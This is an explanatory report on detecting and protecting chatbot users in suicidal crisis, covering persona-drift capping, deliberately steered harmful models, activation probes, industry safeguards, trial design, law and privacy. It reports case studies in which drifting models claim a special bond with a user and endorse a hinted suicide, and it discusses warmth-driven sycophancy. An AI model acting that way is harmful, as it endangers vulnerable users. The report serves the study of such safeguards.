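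The paper reports that capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the models to play harmful characters. Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to these prompts 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so even a 60% reduction would leave a harmful reply rate of about 26% to 35%.

Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised them. This is a much better result than always-on clamping produced in Phi-3 Mini, as described in the previous section. But the researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so capping might do somewhat worse on new ones.

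### Replaying a conversation about self-harm

The evidence on users in distress comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became increasingly attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was cautious at first but later claimed to have a special relationship with the user, and its score on the axis gradually fell. The user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and eventually hinted at suicide. Llama did not recognise the emergency and endorsed the idea.

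The researchers then replayed the same user messages with capping on. Llama still engaged with the user, but it gently suggested talking to other people as well and treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. When another user was withdrawing from everyone, Qwen without capping promised to be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With capping, it offered emotional support and encouraged contact with others.

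These conversations were replayed simulations, not a trial. The user's later messages were written in response to the uncapped model, so they kept escalating no matter what the capped model wrote. A real person might have calmed down, argued or left. A handful of chosen conversations also can't show how often capping prevents this kind of reply. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to handle the situation.

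The method is attractive because it needs no suicide feature. Researchers can compute the axis from role-playing alone, without collecting crisis messages or deciding which direction represents danger. But capping can only hold a model to its usual character, which may already handle a crisis badly. The models in Goel and colleagues' study gave their risky replies without any earlier conversation that could have caused drift.

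### Making harmful models on purpose

Harmful conversations can take months to develop, which makes them hard to study. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, tried to avoid this wait by steering models to behave badly from the start. The eight traits they targeted include downplaying distress, romanticising loss, and validating feelings without offering any guidance.

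They found a direction for each trait by difference of means. Adding even one of these at full strength could make a model incoherent, so they first recorded activations on 500 varied prompts and worked out the main directions in which these vary. They then kept only the part of each trait direction that lies within this ordinary range:

$$v_{\text{projected}} = B^{\top} B\, v$$

The rows of $B$ are the main directions of variation. In a toy model, each activation might have three components, with only the first two varying. Projecting a trait direction of (2, 1, 4) onto the directions that vary gives (2, 1, 0). The intervention loses its largest component, but it no longer pushes the activations in a direction in which they never vary.

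GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), both to single messages and in conversations of 20 turns. These are the averages for the version that expressed the harmful traits most strongly:

| Model | Single message, normal | Single message, harmful version | 20 turns, normal | 20 turns, harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
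| Qwen3-14B | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The harmful versions did worse over 20 turns than on single messages. Some of this could be due to incoherence, especially in the smallest model, whose coherence score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. Llama's coherence score stayed at 84, so incoherence is less likely to explain its low scores.

The normal models' scores stayed high through all 20 turns, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience. But each turn was one sentence from an existing message, so the user never reacted to the model. The test therefore leaves out the feedback between user and model that may drive many spirals.

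Chia and colleagues also gave the models 520 openly harmful requests. The harmful Llama complied with 0.19% of them, compared with 5.38% for the normal one. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that the harmful version was safer.

The researchers had GPT-4o write safety instructions based on the harmful models' typical wording, then repeatedly combined and altered the ones that worked best. In 60 conversations, the final instructions raised the harmful Llama's average score from 2.43 to 2.88, where a 3 means that the reply shows some care but omits key safety steps, such as checking for immediate danger. With three generic safety prompts, the model scored between 2.38 and 2.66. The normal Llama averaged about 4.1 in the main test, so the final instructions recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

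The steering pushed the model towards harm on every turn of the conversation, which may make it harder to correct than a model that has drifted by itself. Written instructions can also lose their influence as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which compares reminders and their timing, cites evidence that models can depart from their instructions within eight rounds. The clinician protocol may therefore need repeating in long conversations. Goel and colleagues tested it only on single posts.

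### Whether capping makes a model colder

Emotional disclosure moves a model away from the Assistant persona, so capping acts most strongly when a user opens up. If capping makes replies more businesslike then, a user who was hoping for support may stop confiding.

No one appears to have published a test of how warm users find a capped model or how supported they feel by it. The closest evidence is that capping didn't lower scores on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. But in EQ-Bench a model judges how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions, and it could do this well while sounding cold.

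The effect of capping may depend on the model. The traits closest to Llama's default character include "patient" and "supportive", so capping could make it kinder than some of the roles it drifts into. Gemma's traits include "calm" and "methodical", which might seem distant to someone in despair.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found separate directions for reacting to a person's feelings, interpreting them and asking about them. Telling a model to adopt a persona changed its empathy scores a lot, but these three directions accounted for only about 3% of the resulting change in activations. Capping a persona axis might therefore leave these directions mostly intact and still change how empathetic the replies are. Since the directions are separate, researchers could also test using capping to keep the model in character and a second intervention to make it ask more about what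 the user is going through.

Some loss of warmth might even make a model safer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to be warm were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' incorrect beliefs, and that the effect was strongest when users expressed sadness. If this extends to beliefs such as "everyone would be better off without me", a slightly cooler model that disagrees could be safer than a warm one that agrees. In the case study, the warmth of Llama's uncapped replies was part of what made them dangerous.

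To settle the question, researchers could collect capped and uncapped replies to the same disclosures, show them unlabeled to people who have been suicidal, and ask which version of the model they would keep talking to. Clinicians could rate the same replies for safety.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

*ContextEcho* (2026), a later study of 23 frontier models from ten organisations, also found persona drift. Some of the models drifted substantially during long coding sessions, where Lu and colleagues had seen little drift. The study measured drift from what the models wrote, not from their activations, and used transcripts that mostly came from other models. Shortening the conversation history, a common way to manage long sessions, didn't reliably reset the drift.

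By contrast, *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that models instructed to be cold gradually used more empathic language over 100 turns, returning towards their default style. Both results could hold if emotional messages push a model away from its default character and ordinary ones let it return. The paper's result is also mild evidence that keeping a model near its default wouldn't make it cold.

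*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study the same contrast and treats the axis as a measuring scale rather than the one true direction for the Assistant. Its results suggest that models may distinguish the Assistant from a role-played character partly through the same mechanisms that distinguish it from a story. Capping could therefore make a model worse at fiction, which some people use to write about their own pain.

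The axis also varies between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed it in 31 languages and found that the cosine between the Chinese and English axes was only 0.62. If a developer used the English axis in a Chinese conversation, a push of 2 units would move the model only about 1.2 units along the Chinese axis, and the rest of the push would change something else. Among the languages with plentiful training text, Chinese was the least aligned with English, but a developer would still need to check the axis and the threshold in each language.

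## What it takes to put a feature-based safeguard into use

A safeguard that reads a model's activations would have to add something to the protections chatbots already have. Companies train their models on crisis conversations, give them written instructions, run separate classifiers and show helpline numbers. OpenAI also has people review some of the most serious cases.

### The protections chatbots have now

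Much of the protection comes from training. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, checked them with outside experts and trained GPT-5 further. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies or gave advice. In a sample of 630 answers from difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On a larger set graded automatically, the new GPT-5 scored 91%, up from 77% for the August version.

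Such scores depend on the test. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October version scored 0.933 in the category for self-harm intent, up from 0.874 for the August version. In the GPT-5.1 card, which OpenAI published in November 2025, the August and October versions both scored 0.893 in that category, but the score for requests for self-harm instructions rose from 0.858 to 0.943.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on all of its tests of harder conversations, in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. These tests are the closest published match to the case of the user who wants help with a text to their sister.

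Anthropic also trains Claude for these conversations, then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation in the Claude app. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout:

| Model | With the app's system prompt | Without it |
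|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94% | 60% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% |
| Opus 5 | 90% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% | 63% |

The system prompt instructions cut Fable 5.1's failures from 40% to 6% without changing the model, which is consistent with the success of the clinician protocol in Goel and colleagues' study. Instructions can also be updated quickly to fix problems. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt. A company that builds on the model without such instructions gets a failure rate closer to 40%.

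A new safeguard would therefore have to improve on 94%. That figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the test couldn't detect a rise to 97%. Comparisons over time are also uncertain because Anthropic regularly updates its tests. In Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% without a system prompt, well above the newer models in the table. The newer models may be worse, or the test may be harder.

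Other safeguards run outside the model. Anthropic runs a small classifier on conversations in the Claude app. When it flags possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide, a banner appears with helplines from ThroughLine, a company whose list covers more than 170 countries. This helps avoid giving American numbers to people in other countries.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which apply safety guidelines more consistently. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to carry short "safety summaries" from one conversation to the next. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries improved safe responses by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several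 conversations. In OpenAI's checks, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about what a user wrote.

Google takes a more restrictive approach. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) surveyed six AI companies for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups. It found that, as of February 2026, Gemini redirected users to crisis resources and didn't continue the conversation when it classified a prompt as highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that giving someone a crisis number and ending the conversation isn't necessarily adequate support by clinical standards.

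Character.AI, the companion app whose characters often missed suicide plans in Liao and colleagues' test, stopped allowing open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. That protects teenagers whose age the company identifies correctly, but not adults.

The deployed safeguard most like a probe is a classifier used with Ash, a mental health chatbot. The classifier works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to represent a text. Stamatis and colleagues report that its developers trained it on real usage instead of invented examples. But the classifier is independent of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether using the chatbot's own activations would work better.

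### Probes already run in production, for cyberattacks

Anthropic uses a probe on activations to prevent misuse of Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, the probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That model's output and the probe's verdict together determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

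None of the company documents described here mentions a probe on activations for detecting users in crisis. Anthropic describes its suicide classifier as a separate model that scans the content of conversations, and OpenAI refers only to "automated monitoring systems". Saltz and Leibowicz list classifiers, filters and banners. Anthropic does mention "real-time probes" among the safeguards it left out of its harmlessness and mental health tests, but doesn't say there which harms they cover. Companies don't publish every detail of their safeguards, so a crisis probe could already be in use.

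Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. A model the size of Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce a token. A linear probe on one layer's 4,096 numbers adds about 8,000, or one two-millionth as many. The second model and false alarms are larger burdens. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber classifiers still block some harmless requests.

A similar two-stage design could make crisis alarms more accurate. The earlier detector, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, produced 1,425 true alarms and 49,925 false ones per million users. If a second model confirmed 90% of the true alarms and rejected 98% of the false ones, about 1,280 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. This would raise the share of correct alarms from 3% to 56%, and the second model would have to examine only about 5% of users.

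The second stage also misses some users in crisis whom the first stage flagged, reducing overall sensitivity from 95% to 85.5%. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Both could wrongly flag an essay on suicide prevention, for example, and if they often shared such mistakes, the second stage would remove far fewer false alarms.

The cyber system's response wouldn't work for a crisis system either. Blocking a hacking request may prevent harm, but blocking a disclosure of suicidal thoughts would leave the person alone with them. Switching the conversation to a model that handles crises better might help, which is the aim of OpenAI's routing.

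Training data for crisis conversations would also be harder to produce. Anthropic expanded its cyber data with attacks written by automated systems, which makes sense because real attackers can use such systems too, but simulated messages from people in despair are a weaker substitute for real ones.

### From labelled conversations to a working alarm

A crisis probe has to be trained on real conversations, labelled by people qualified to judge them. In Ash's random sample, 1% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. At that rate, clinicians would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find 1,000 examples. An existing classifier could preselect likely cases, but then the probe would be trained mostly on cases that classifier already detects.

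Users also need to agree to have their conversations used to build a safeguard. Stamatis and colleagues used data only from users who had consented to research, and Anthropic tested Claude on real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. Sending feedback may not count as consent to help build a suicide detector. People who share their conversations may also write more openly than those who don't. Participants in a March 2026 Partnership on AI workshop suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers.

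Clinicians then have to decide what the probe should detect. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back again within one conversation, and that clinicians disagree about whether to assign risk levels at all. A narrower target, such as whether the chatbot should ask about suicide at this point, would be easier to label. Clinicians could judge that from the transcript without predicting who will die, and the label would match the alarm's purpose. Self-injury without suicidal intent would need a separate label because it calls for a different conversation.

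A probe works only on the model whose activations it learned from. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, so they could share a probe, but a conversation that moved to Opus 4.8 would need another. Developers would have to run the labelled conversations through each new model, retrain the probe and repeat the tests. New models can appear within weeks of each other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added two more GPT-6 models to its system card on 22 September. Retraining and testing are easy to automate if the company keeps the conversations, but keeping them conflicts with a promise to delete sensitive data quickly.

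The cut-off also needs checking in each language and age group, because a single global cut-off could cause more false alarms in one group and miss more people in danger in another. Suppose a probe's scores for safe English conversations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for conversations with someone in danger average 4.2 with the same spread. A cut-off of 2.58 gives 0.5% false alarms and about 95% sensitivity. If every score is half a point higher in another language, the false-alarm rate there rises to 1.9%, nearly four times as high. If every score is half a point lower, sensitivity falls to 87%.

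Anthropic tests single messages about suicide in seven languages, but Saltz and Leibowicz focused on English. Yet 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. Translating the labelled examples wouldn't be enough, because people in different cultures express distress in different ways. Young people may also use words that older annotators don't recognise.

Before launch, developers would need to check that the safeguard doesn't make other conversations worse. When OpenAI tested safety summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. A probe that changes replies should pass the same test, and a harder one that uses conversations with the people it is most likely to flag by mistake, such as students writing about suicide, bereaved relatives and people worried about a friend.

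### What happens after an alarm

An alarm helps only if it leads to a useful response. The system could have the model ask a question, add the clinician protocol to the model's instructions, switch to another model or bring in a person. Bringing in a person is the hardest of these to do for hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a safeguard that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If an automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message that asks them to check in with the user and gives no details of the chat.

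OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. In Coppersmith and colleagues' study, elevated suicidal thinking lasted only one to three hours on average, so even an hour's wait could take up much of the time when help matters most. The suggestion to contact the friend directly comes before the review, which partly makes up for the delay.

Human review also limits how many false alarms the system can tolerate. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had enrolled, and 0.15% of them were in danger. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would send reviewers about 11,400 true cases and 40,000 false ones a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 107 people working full time. At 95% specificity, it would take about eight times as many people.

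The feature goes further than anything Saltz and Leibowicz had found in February 2026. They knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly with human support or alerted the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police because of users' privacy. Clinicians sometimes use a "warm handoff", introducing a patient directly to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression or anxiety in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral. A chatbot that shows a phone number is closer to an electronic referral than to a warm handoff.

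Once the safeguard is running, clinicians must read randomly chosen conversations as well as review its alarms, because the alarms don't include the people it misses. If they find no misses among $n$ genuine cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that a safeguard misses fewer than 5% of cases therefore takes at least 60 genuine cases. At Ash's rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find that many, or about 40,000 if only 0.15% of conversations involved risk. A company would have to repeat this after major updates and for each group it wanted to check.

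### Who can do this work

Reading activations requires access to the model while it runs. For Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly only the companies that make them have this access, because they don't publish the models' weights. A mental health service that uses one of these models through a programming interface can write its own instructions and run its own text classifier, but it can't add a probe.

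Anyone who hosts an open model can build a feature-based safeguard for it, but they also become responsible for that safeguard. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how Meta offers developers Llama Guard, a separate safety model with a category for suicide and self-harm, but lets them decide whether to use it. Even if a small company published a good probe for an open model, many apps that use the model might never install it.

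Outside researchers could develop methods on open models and then test them inside a company under a confidentiality agreement. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a proposed auditing framework in which stricter levels of assurance require deep access and continuous monitoring. Without outside checks like these, the public would have to rely on companies to assess their own crisis probes.

### How large a trial would have to be

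None of these tests would show that a safeguard saves lives. For that, researchers would have to assign people at random to a chatbot with or without it and compare how many die or attempt suicide. If a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of the other has the outcome, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

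The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on the chance of mistaking random variation for an effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose the outcome affects 1 in 10,000 people during the trial, and the safeguard halves it. Then $p_1$ is 0.0001, $p_2$ is 0.00005, and $n$ is about 470,000 people per group. Of the 940,000 people in the trial, about 47 without the safeguard and 24 with it would have the outcome.

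Halving the outcome is also optimistic for a change to a chatbot. If the safeguard reduced it by a fifth, the trial would need about 3.5 million people in each group.

A large chatbot company could find that many users, but learning what happened to them would be harder, because the company can't tell whether someone who stopped writing has died, recovered or moved to another app. Researchers would need consent to link accounts to medical or death records, and the people most worried about others learning of their suicidal thoughts might refuse.

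The trial could be much smaller if it included only users whom a detector had already flagged. If 1 in 100 of them had the outcome, about 4,700 people per group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. But it would be unethical to give the comparison group no help, so the trial would have to compare the new safeguard with existing ones. That would probably make the difference between groups smaller, so the trial would need more people to detect it.

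Researchers could measure things that happen sooner and more often:

- whether the reply meets a clinical standard
- whether the user answers a direct question about suicide
- whether they contact a helpline or a friend
- how strong their suicidal thoughts are a few hours later

All of these measures could mislead. A good reply may not help, and a click on a helpline number doesn't mean anyone called. People may not answer a follow-up survey, or may deny suicidal thoughts in it, as they do with doctors. Counting alarms would be worse, because a safeguard that scared users into silence would produce fewer alarms and look like a success. Measuring suicidal thoughts a few hours later is probably the best of these options, provided the researchers report how many people in each group didn't respond.

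OpenAI's and Anthropic's results mostly concern the quality of replies. For example, OpenAI estimated that its 2025 changes reduced undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. It also bars companies from operating these chatbots without a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. People harmed by a violation can sue.

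New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025. They require reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and a referral to crisis services, and the state's attorney general enforces them.

Neither law requires a particular detection technology, so a company could comply with a text classifier and a helpline message. Counting referrals would also make a company look more active if its detector raised many false alarms.

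The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. Makers of general chatbots mostly avoid this category by disclaiming medical purposes. Anthropic, for example, writes that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition." A company that advertised a feature for measuring a user's suicide risk would have a harder time disclaiming a medical purpose than one that showed a helpline banner.

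Lawsuits may influence companies more than either state's rules. The parents of the 16-year-old Californian mentioned in the previous section sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its moderation system flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. The mother of a 14-year-old in Florida sued Character.AI in 2024, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

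The case against OpenAI shows why better detection might worry a company's lawyers. A system that identifies a user in danger creates a record that the company could have known about the danger. This could discourage companies from trying to detect such users, although a company that chose not to try might also struggle to defend that choice in court.

Partnership on AI's guidance is voluntary and at an early stage. Participants in its workshop agreed that companies shouldn't measure their systems only against their own standards. They called for shared benchmarks, common practices for responding to a crisis, and a larger role for people who have been suicidal.

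### Reading a user's state without their knowledge

A probe is appealing because it might infer something the user hasn't said, but many people would object to that even if they accept a filter for explicit statements. It wouldn't necessarily collect more data than a text classifier, which already examines private messages. A company could also use the same method to detect lonely or desperate users and target advertising at them. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbot users lack the protections that American law gives to medical records, and often don't know how long companies keep their disclosures or whether those disclosures are used to train models.

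Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, argue that people in severe distress need to understand a chatbot better than other users do, because distress can make new information harder to process and advice from an apparent authority easier to accept. They want users to be able to understand how a reply was produced, know the limits of the support and what triggers them, and reflect on the answer before acting on it. They also call for a clear way for users to challenge how the system has treated them.

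Putting a crisis probe into use would mean explaining to users, before any crisis, what the system looks for, who might see the result and what actions that result can trigger. Trusted Contact partly does this, because users choose the contact in advance and learn that this person may be notified. Users could also say in advance whether they would prefer a question, a helpline number or a message to a friend.

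Telling users about the safeguard has a drawback, since people who know what triggers an alarm can avoid it. Patients already hide suicidal thoughts from doctors for fear of losing control over what happens next. But secrecy would probably do more harm once users found out. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on an earlier system card, recounts that Anthropic announced that, in a narrow set of cases related to AI development, it would alter requests and steer its model without telling users. After a strong backlash, the company changed course within 48 hours and made the intervention visible. People would have much more reason to object to hidden steering in a conversation about whether they want to live.

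A more detailed explanation doesn't guarantee that users will understand more. Pendse and colleagues cite a review that found that fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI systems had tested the explanations on people. They warn that extra detail could make a chatbot seem more authoritative. A short, plain notice, written and tested with the help of people who have been suicidal, would be better than a technical description of activations.

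### Acting before the proof is complete

People in crisis are already using chatbots, and a trial of nearly a million people may never happen. Saltz and Leibowicz cite data suggesting that up to one in eight American adolescents turns to chatbots for mental health support. Companies introduced helpline banners, routing and trusted contacts without first proving that they prevent deaths, so it would be odd to require that proof only for a probe.

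If a probe only triggers a gentle question to the user, many false alarms are acceptable, so reasonable accuracy and a check for side effects may be enough. Before a company lets an alarm trigger a message to a relative, it should know how often the alarm is wrong and what happened to people after earlier notifications. Clinicians should rate steered replies before the company uses steering with users, because a mistake could make the reply worse when the user most needs a good one.

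A company could first compare the probe with its existing classifier on older conversations from people who had consented. If it instead ran the probe silently on live conversations, the probe might detect someone in danger whom the classifier had missed, and the company would have that information without acting on it. After the initial test, the live probe could add a question for the user whenever the two systems disagreed. Introducing that question to randomly chosen users at different times would also allow a fair comparison between users who have the safeguard and those who don't yet, which becomes much harder once everyone has it.
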